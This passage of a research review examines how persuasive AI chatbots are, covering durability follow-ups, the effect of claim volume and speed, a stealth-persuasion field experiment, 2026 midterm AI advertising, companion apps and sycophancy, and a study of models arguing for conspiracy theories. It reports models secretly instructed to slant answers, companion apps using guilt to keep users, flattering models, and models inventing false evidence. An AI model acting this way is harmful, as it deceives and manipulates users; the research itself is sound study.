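In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the opinion experiments rated the same policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. People in the donation experiment received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

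Ten months after one short conversation, about 85 per cent of the effect had gone, but the remaining shift of nearly two points is large by the standards of political persuasion. The effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements, by comparison, had gone within a week. The remaining shift is also hard to explain as politeness. However, the researchers decided on the follow-up later and did not register a plan for it in advance, as they had for the main experiments.

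The immediate figure matters more for a vote next week, but for a vote next year much depends on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, and evidence on that is limited. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people with a financial incentive tried to persuade others to choose right or wrong quiz answers. Claude was more persuasive in both cases, but it became less persuasive over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders did not. Quiz answers aren't political opinions, and the model is old, but the result is still a reason not to assume that each conversation with a chatbot adds another 13 points.

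### Why earlier studies found a draw

Until 2025, the usual finding was that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an AI advantage of 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers ordinarily vary), with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.09. Huang and Wang's earlier meta-analysis of 121 experiments, described in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, also found no difference in attitudes or behaviour, although AI was worse at changing what people intended to do.

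These averages are weak evidence about current systems. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the studies they found tested models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of their 12 comparisons used a single written message, so the AI could not reply to anyone. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. When the researchers analysed model, format and topic together, they estimated that conversation was about half a standard deviation more persuasive than single messages. But the same analysis made GPT-3 look more persuasive than GPT-4, and 12 results are too few to separate the effects of all three factors.

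Three of the seven studies involved an exchange. In one of them, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political party.

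Without personal data about the participant, GPT-4 did about as well as a human opponent. With it, the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's view were 81 per cent higher than in an ordinary debate between two people. The paper originally reported that GPT-4 also did better with personal data than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error, and that difference was no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal data beat people, but not that the data were the reason.

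Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and its human opponents wrote more than it did. This detail of the experiment looks more important now than it did in 2025.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Two larger projects appeared in December 2025. In *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of them. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, acknowledge the voter's views and argue from facts. It slightly strengthened the views of people who already agreed with it and had more effect on those who didn't.

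The chatbot that supported Harris moved likely Trump voters by about four points on a 100-point scale. The effects on opponents were larger in Canada and Poland, at closer to ten points, probably because most Americans had little left to learn about Trump. About a third of the shift remained weeks later (Petrova, 2025, *AI can change political opinions*). These shifts occurred even though participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

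*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*) examined which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the figure was 52 per cent. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages, but the *Science* study was far larger and could detect smaller differences.

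Vargiu and Nai (2025), discussing both projects in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, suggest that chatbots could be much more influential than ordinary campaign media because they can reply to people. That seems right when the comparison is with advertisements, but canvassers can reply too.

Bigger models were more persuasive, but not by much. In the *Science* study, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Post-training, the stage when developers shape how a model behaves with users after it has learned from its main body of text, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size but had different post-training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

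Hackenburg and colleagues also tried post-training designed only for persuasion. They used about 56,000 conversations to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most. This added an average of 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of models that anyone can download. One small model among them, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. The reward model helped the leading commercial models much less, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter.

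The model's instructions also made a difference. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some techniques from the study of human persuasion did worse than the simple instruction, including arguing from the listener's moral values and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader listens without judgement and swaps personal stories.

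The instruction to use many facts worked best on the models that responded with the most factual claims. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under that instruction and fewer than ten under the others, but a larger share of its claims were wrong when it was told to use many facts. Across the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

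### Why personal data added so little

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation in three ways. They put a person's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations that included such details, and trained a reward model to choose replies suited to the person. The later methods also used nine facts such as age and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than one point.

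Tailoring helps only if different people need different arguments. Suppose the best argument for the tram is that it will take cars off the main road, and that this persuades commuters and pensioners about equally. Knowing that the voter is a commuter then doesn't help the persuader, whereas three more good facts about traffic would help with both groups. The advertising experiments of 2016 had already suggested that tailoring might add little, since Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally to the same advertisements.

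The experiment also had a demanding baseline, because a chatbot with no data on the voter can still adapt to what she types. If she says that the tax worries her, it can address that worry, which her age and party would probably not have predicted well. The 0.43 points therefore measure what having data in advance adds to a conversation that already adapts to her. The value of adapting during the conversation is part of the other 8.5 points.

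These experiments suggest that a campaign would gain more from a better-trained model with more to say than from a longer file on each voter, and that people who worried about Cambridge Analytica were worrying about the wrong thing. The experiments don't show what a company could do with years of someone's private chats, which would reveal much more than nine facts.

Combining the best choice of model, instructions, training and personalisation moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Those conversations contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, four times as many as usual.

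### Slowing the AI down

If AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims, people should be able to catch up by making more of them. In the second of the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool and two four-hour sessions to use it. The debaters could read the instructions given to the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place.

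Afterwards the debaters made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is larger than the 4.6 in the table because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment.)

In the first experiment, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The researchers then reduced the AI's throughput, the rate at which a persuader delivers text, by making it write replies of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6. This also helps explain why GPT-4, which wrote a sentence or two at a time in the 2025 debates, did about as well as people.

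Some of the AI's normal advantage came from the rules of the chat. Nobody could paste in text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. These rules were reasonable, because people might otherwise have pasted in AI-written answers. But a campaign office could give its staff hundreds of prepared paragraphs, which would make them much faster than these debaters.

Slowing the AI down cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by almost 12 points, and their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about seven. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear difference in persuasive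 effect between AI and people.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. An increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent, implies that the coached debaters went from about three claims per conversation to fewer than five. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive than each of the AI's, perhaps because the debaters chose them better or explained them more fully. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims on its own, since the handicap changed both the length of the AI's replies and the delay before them.

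The 2026 study did test one rival explanation, which the quiz experiment had suggested: that language models are more persuasive than people because they express more conviction. In the 2026 conversations, the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did but also hedged less, and controlling for this did not reduce its lead.

When the *Science* study came out, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, called it an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not humans. The 2026 experiments suggest that it does help humans, because among the human persuaders, too, those who made more claims changed more minds. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, values or listening, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied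 on facts.

### Is speed a new mechanism?

The mechanism test is whether AI changes beliefs in a new way. An AI can produce claims faster than any person can type them. Whether that speed counts as a new mechanism depends on how the extra claims affect the reader.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention three possible reasons why making more claims persuades people. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular voter. Or the voter might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them. Psychologists have known about all three for a long time. In 1984 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo showed that people who don't much care about an issue are more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments are weak. Debaters have also exploited the effect of making many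 claims. In the 1990s the anthropologist Eugenie Scott coined the phrase "Gish gallop" for the creationist Duane Gish's habit of making more claims than an opponent had time to answer.

On this view, the AI's advantage over human persuaders is that it can produce a lot of relevant information much faster than they can. The slowed-down AI tied with the coached debaters, which supports this view.

The opposing argument is that a large enough increase in speed can produce a different effect, as when still photographs shown at 24 a second appear to move. Similarly, McKenna's worry about sheer volume might apply even within one conversation, if a voter who can check two facts about the tram gives up at twelve and starts accepting them. A leaflet can also contain twelve facts, but it can't produce them in answer to a doubt she has just expressed. The *Science* study found that conversation adds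 a good deal to what a written message achieves.

The hypothesis that the AI persuaded readers by overwhelming them is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, so if the AI had overwhelmed its readers, its effects should have faded faster than those of the human persuaders. They didn't, although the remaining effects were too small to compare precisely. Readers were also under little time pressure, since they could be inactive for four minutes before the chat timed out, and 294 words take little more than a minute to read. Even if the AI did overwhelm people, the tactic isn't new, since Gish used it in lectures decades ago.

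So the AI's faster delivery of claims looks like an old mechanism on a larger scale. It may still matter for the defence test, because human persuaders used to be slow enough to give people time to think of objections. A spoken version of the experiment would test the speed explanation harder. An AI can't speak claims much faster than a person can, so if speed explains its lead, it should lose most of that lead. If it kept the lead, the case for a new mechanism would be stronger.

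## Whether the effect appears outside experiments

Everyone in the experiments with debaters and canvassers had already agreed to a conversation. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and most experiments test only the second. A field experiment from June to October 2026 tested both, using a chatbot that people relied on for everyday tasks.

### A chatbot that argued on the side

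Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied stealth persuasion, in which a system does not reveal that it is trying to persuade. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and most other features of commercial products. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and paid those who signed up to use it.

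After four weeks, when people had got used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version with a secret instruction about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. Whenever a conversation touched on topics like jobs or taxes, this version was supposed to add a sentence or two against the user's own view of the policy, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 people used the chatbot without that instruction. The researchers assigned 632 of these people to finish with a single conversation, during the final survey, in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. About 510 of the 632 answered that survey. Everyone else who answered it chatted with a chatbot about the autumn instead.

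| Shift towards the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| In standard deviations | 0.034 (just below 0 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| On a yes-or-no question about $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (17 to 25) |

The overt conversation persuaded people about as much as such conversations usually do. A five-point scale spans four points, so a shift of 0.49 is about 12 points on the 0 to 100 scale used in other studies, close to the 13 that AI achieved against the debaters. These participants were therefore not unusually hard to persuade. The stealth effect is about one point on the 0 to 100 scale. It is barely statistically significant, and the difference on the yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance.

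Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because they measure a chatbot's effect once a persuasive conversation is under way, and few such conversations start on their own. The researchers chose basic income partly because it is easy to bring up, but after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then gave every participant an economics story in their daily news digest and some suggested topics about money. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen at least one mention, and the chatbot had raised the policy in about 3.4 per cent of their conversations.

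On most political subjects, it would have had fewer chances to persuade people. Immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and abortion in 0.04 per cent. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for a week in late September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Those shares may well rise in the last days before a vote, and a small share of a huge number of conversations can still be a lot of people. But for the defence test, the figures are evidence that people are still protected by how little time most of them spend talking about politics, even with a chatbot.

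### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

Rare exposure to the arguments does not fully explain why the stealth effect was small. Velez and colleagues estimate that seeing at least one such argument moved people by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

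The stealth conversations also contained very little argument. Their sentences about basic income typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. If AI persuades mainly by supplying many relevant claims, we should expect a passing remark in an answer about household budgets to have little effect.

Timing explains some of the gap too. The researchers measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, whereas a stealth remark could be weeks old when opinion was measured. In an earlier test on the same platform, participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and three weeks later the difference was 0.10. If the effect of the overt conversation about basic income had faded at the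 same rate, it would have been about 0.22 after three weeks, still more than six times the stealth effect.

The social media test also suggests that hiding the purpose doesn't prevent persuasion, since a concealed instruction worked reasonably well once people were discussing the subject. The chatbot in the main experiment lacked a user who wanted to talk about basic income.

The stealth group rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, by a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company that tried harder to persuade users would be easier to catch and would lose customers. That is plausible. The stealth group didn't use the chatbot any less during the study, but this tells us little because the researchers were paying everyone to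 hold at least ten conversations a week.

This is probably the most direct test so far of McKenna's fear that a supplier could quietly change what its product argues. It is reassuring about one fairly mild version of that change, but a company could also retrain the model, favour certain sources, or slant its answers on many subjects for years. On the other hand, people have firmer views about abortion than about basic income and would be harder to persuade. The participants knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive material, which may have made them more guarded. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks after the first but dropped it because the effect was already so small, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

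### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reported that by early September campaigns had spent just under $80 million on at least 164 advertisements they had made or altered with AI. In October, Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) put the total at $137 million. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put it at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024.

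These totals are probably too low, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and 69 per cent of the advertisements in the September count carried no disclaimer. Even so, total advertising spending had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026), so the known AI advertisements made up less than 3 per cent of it. Most of that money presumably went on airtime, which costs the same whether or not AI made the video.

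About 90 per cent of the advertisements came from Republican-affiliated groups. A year earlier, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had predicted that one party would do most of the experimenting, and that this could give it a systematic advantage if AI worked even partly as well as promised. The first prediction was right, but the Republicans did badly. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often imitated in fake videos, won the Texas Senate race.

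Tadepalli further argues that if AI messages were changing minds, the party that sent most of them should have outperformed its polls. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats, who sent fewer, by about four points in key races.

That is decent evidence against an enormous effect, but it can't rule out a small one. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and a party that expects to lose may try more new things. Polls also miss by several points for reasons unrelated to advertising, as they did in 2020, when they missed in the other direction. AI could have gained the Republicans half a point in every one of these races without anyone noticing. To detect an effect that small, a campaign would have to choose at random who received the messages, as the campaigns in Kalla and Broockman's trials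 did.

The advertisements are also a poor test of the kind of AI that did well in experiments, because a video can't respond to a voter. Campaigns mostly used AI out of voters' sight. The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC, 2026) surveyed its members and found that most still used AI for internal tasks, such as drafting proposals and summarising research.

### How many voters a text message reaches

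Some campaigns have used AI chatbots to talk with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who used them to text voters. Parsi called himself "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to give residents a say over new data centres. He said that using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. Such chatbots work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

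A person nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026). Most voters don't reply. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, gives a response rate of 1.7 per cent for one campaign. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells these chatbots, gave NPR a higher figure of 5 to 10 per cent. But he also said that the firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about one conversation for every hundred texts. Both claims could be true if voters got several texts each, or if many replies didn't lead to a conversation. Either way, 1.7 per cent is believable.

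With a response rate like that, the average effect across a campaign's list of voters would be small even if AI persuaded many of those who replied. Suppose 1.7 per cent of the voters on the list reply, and each of them moves by 13.9 points, slightly more than AI's average in the experiments with debaters. If nobody else moves, the average shift across the list is 0.017 × 13.9, or about 0.24 points.

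The effect fades over time. About a third of it remained some weeks later in the American part of Lin and colleagues' election study, as PsyPost also reports. In the experiments with debaters, about 15 per cent remained after ten months. The table applies both rates to three levels of reach.

| Share of the list that has the conversation | Average shift at once | Some weeks later | Ten months later |
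|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, the reported response | 0.24 points | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| 10%, the top of Santalucia's range | 1.4 points | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 100%, as in an experiment | 13.9 points | 4.6 | 2.1 |

Even the first row is a generous estimate. It counts everyone who replies as having had the whole conversation, including people who only write back to say "stop". Santalucia says just 10 to 20 per cent of those who reply exchange ten or more texts. The calculation also ignores anyone the messages put off, such as the woman in Cleveland who told NPR she gets up to five political texts a day and finds them "super, super" annoying.

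A campaign working from such a list would gain less from a better model than from getting more people to talk to it. Doubling the model's persuasive effect would double the average shift, while raising the response rate from 1.7 to 10 per cent would multiply it by nearly six. A company whose assistant people already use every day starts much nearer the bottom row, but daily use doesn't guarantee that people will discuss the subject. The field experiment's participants held plenty of conversations, and the subject hardly came up.

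### Phone calls and covert campaigns

A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* tested AI persuasion by telephone. According to *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Век, researchers from Brigham Young University and Purdue University had an AI system call about 4,300 American adults and talk to each for two or three minutes. The system used GPT-4o and one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked for each person's view on spending for either defence or help for the poor, then gave several arguments for the opposite view.

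On average, people moved towards the AI's position, and moved further on defence. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Women changed their answers more than men, although that is only a correlation.

AI can evidently persuade people without its typing speed, since a voice can't deliver hundreds of words in a second. The study doesn't show whether AI would still be more persuasive than people without that speed, because it compared the synthetic voices with one another and not with human callers. It also shows little about how many people a campaign could reach. The participants had agreed to take part and knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, whereas a campaign would be calling people who may not pick up.

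Governments that run covert influence operations have fewer scruples than campaigns but as much trouble finding an audience. Tadepalli describes OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation has spread beyond the accounts that started it. Many of them used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

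This evidence is old and covers only the operations that OpenAI caught. Successful operations may have gone unnoticed. AI can also help propagandists without making their material more persuasive. In 2025, Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the old ones, but it still had to find readers.

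### When people seek the conversation out

Reach is much less of a problem when people seek out opposing arguments. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there. Their draft paper reported that the AI changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary commenters. The researchers gave up plans to publish after the forum's moderators and users objected. Many of the ordinary commenters had also probably written their replies quickly. Even so, the reported effect is far larger than any from the field experiment or the midterms.

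Few people spend much time on debate forums, but many more talk to companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend or partner, or use a general assistant in the same way. Persuasion and dependence are separate, though easy to confuse in these conversations. Someone can rely on a chatbot for comfort every night without changing an opinion, or change one after ten minutes with a stranger they never speak to again. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) treat persuasion and the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking as separate mechanisms, though they expect each to make the other worse. Dependence could make persuasion easier by giving the chatbot more opportunities to persuade and leaving the user with fewer other people to ask.

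Most of the controlled evidence is about dependence. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation for four weeks. Those who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those with no set topic, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. People who used it most were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. The study didn't measure whether anyone's opinions had changed.

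Companion apps try to persuade users to keep talking. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye, popular companion apps responded with emotional pressure about two times in five, such as by invoking guilt or hinting at something left unsaid. In their experiments, replies like these raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. These tactics fit the loose definition of manipulation well, but they changed what people did in the next few minutes, and nobody has shown that they would change a vote.

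Flattery comes closer to changing beliefs. AI researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or praises them more than it should. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, a sycophantic model made participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

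Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar in politics. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic one and thought it was unbiased. These experiments were short, so they can't show what months of agreement would do.

The usual measure of persuasion, the average change in a group's views, could miss the effect of chatbots that agree with their users. Suppose half of a group rate the tram at 60 and the other half at 40, and each person then spends a week with a chatbot that agrees with them. If the first half move to 65 and the second to 35, everyone has moved by five points, but the average is still 50 and the measured persuasive effect is zero. Neither tram campaign has gained from the change, but the two halves will find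 it harder to talk to each other.

Flattery may also hinder deliberate persuasion. Velez and colleagues generated overtly persuasive replies to real user messages. A program that predicts which answers users will like scored these replies well below the stealth ones. A company that wants people to enjoy its product therefore has a reason not to argue with them. This gives users some protection against propaganda, but not against having their own opinions repeated back to them.

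A few users may be in much more danger than these averages suggest. Journalists and psychiatrists have described people whose delusions deepened over weeks of conversation with a chatbot that went along with them. This is the closest thing so far to the doxastic vulnerability that psychedelic therapists worry about. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or more than half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show how many would have had those symptoms anyway, and the case reports don't show whether a chatbot caused a delusion or went along with one that had already begun.

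Ordinary users may also let an assistant settle questions for them even when it does not flatter or pressure them. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call this "belief offloading" in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. People offload a belief when they rely on an outside source to form, keep or revise a view that then guides what they do, whereas saving a phone number instead of memorising it offloads information.

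Guingrich and colleagues give three conditions, which the tram voter's case illustrates. First, she adopts a view of the tram at least partly because of how an assistant presented it. Second, she reasons or acts on that view, perhaps by signing a petition. Third, her thinking about the tram still follows the assistant's original answer months later, in other settings. In their own example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it recommends Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to be seen as posh, which a recommendation for a cheaper shop would have avoided. Guingrich and colleagues also expect a change in one belief to spread to closely connected beliefs.

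Nobody has to intend any of this, so it would not count as persuasion under O'Keefe's definition. But the conditions also fit someone who gets all their opinions from one newspaper. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an AI system frames the matter in a way the user would not have arrived at alone, rather than just passing on a belief somebody already holds, but good columnists do that too. The more convincing difference is that a columnist covers a few subjects a week, while an assistant will answer whatever the voter wonders about.

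The paper is conceptual and presents no data, so how often people offload beliefs in this sense is still unknown. Researchers could test for the third condition by giving people assistants that answer the same political questions with different emphases. After several months, they could take the assistants away and see whose views still match the answers they received. The field experiment's platform could probably support this, but the researchers would need to recruit people who already ask a chatbot about politics, and those people may be the hardest to persuade.

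## Whether people persuaded by AI are responding to good reasons

A chatbot can mislead people by giving them factual claims, even though this looks like the most respectable way to change their minds. Suppose a campaign's chatbot makes twelve claims about traffic to the tram voter, and they lead her to support the tram. The campaign has given her only reasons, she has recognised them as reasons, and the campaign intended this, so the conversation meets Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion. It would arguably still meet them if four of the claims were false and nobody at the campaign knew. She could reason well from what she heard and still be wrong about the tram.

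To avoid that, she has to judge either the claims or whoever is making them. If people were good at either, an AI that persuades with facts would mostly move them towards the truth. Researchers have tested both abilities, and the results are not very encouraging.

### False claims that work as well as true ones

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their persuaders' messages through an automatic fact-checker, which picked out the checkable claims and searched the web for each one. Across the 13 groups of persuaders, the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 89 per cent for the number of all claims. If participants had been discounting the false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor, because counting the false ones would only have added noise.

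The gap between the two figures is only suggestive, because it rests on just thirteen averages and because persuaders who make more claims usually make a greater number of accurate ones too. But participants' ratings are consistent with it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

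This doesn't make the participants foolish. Sperber and colleagues argue that people check a claim against the beliefs it brings to mind. A voter who hears that a tram cut car traffic in another city by 8 per cent has no relevant beliefs to check the figure against.

These are still correlations, since nobody randomly assigned persuaders to say false things. A better test would assign the same AI to argue either the true or the false side.

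### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to an AI instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automatic fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

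| Model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims that were false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o with an instruction to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
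| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The difference between the two directions in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The last three models, from the fourth experiment, had explicit permission to invent evidence, and they didn't consistently do better on either side. So when the AI wasn't instructed to be accurate, arguing for the truth gave it no reliable advantage in shifting average belief. In the first two experiments, participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the conspiracy. They may also have found it more agreeable, because it supported an idea they already half believed.

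The true side had one advantage that does not show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Many people who heard the false case came to think there might be something in the theory, while a smaller number who heard the true case gave it up more or less completely.

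Everyone in these experiments started out uncertain, which probably matters a good deal. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models argued for true and false answers equally well when the listener had little confidence, but did relatively worse with falsehoods when the listener was already confident of the truth. This is how vigilance should work if people check claims against what they know. But it isn't very reassuring if, as the paper suggests, people mostly ask AI about things they are unsure of.

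### Corrections and the instruction to be accurate

After the final ratings, Costello and colleagues told the misled participants what the AI had done, and a second AI conversation rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its original level. Ending lower makes some sense, because learning that an advocate needed false evidence is a reason to think less of the case. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour started at 49, rose to 99 after the first conversation, and ended at 10.

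The corrections show that the new beliefs could be reversed. But the corrections came immediately, from a source that knew exactly which claims were false, along with an admission of deception. A campaign's chatbot would provide none of this. Someone whose belief goes from 49 to 99 to 10 in one sitting may be responding to reasons, or may just be agreeing with whoever spoke last.

Instructing the model to be accurate had a more useful effect. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to persuade people using only truthful arguments, whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. The instruction reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two thirds but hardly changed its ability to argue against them.

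Part of the fall came from the conversations, about 15 per cent, in which the model failed to argue for the theory as assigned, often because it began by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the opposite. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's.

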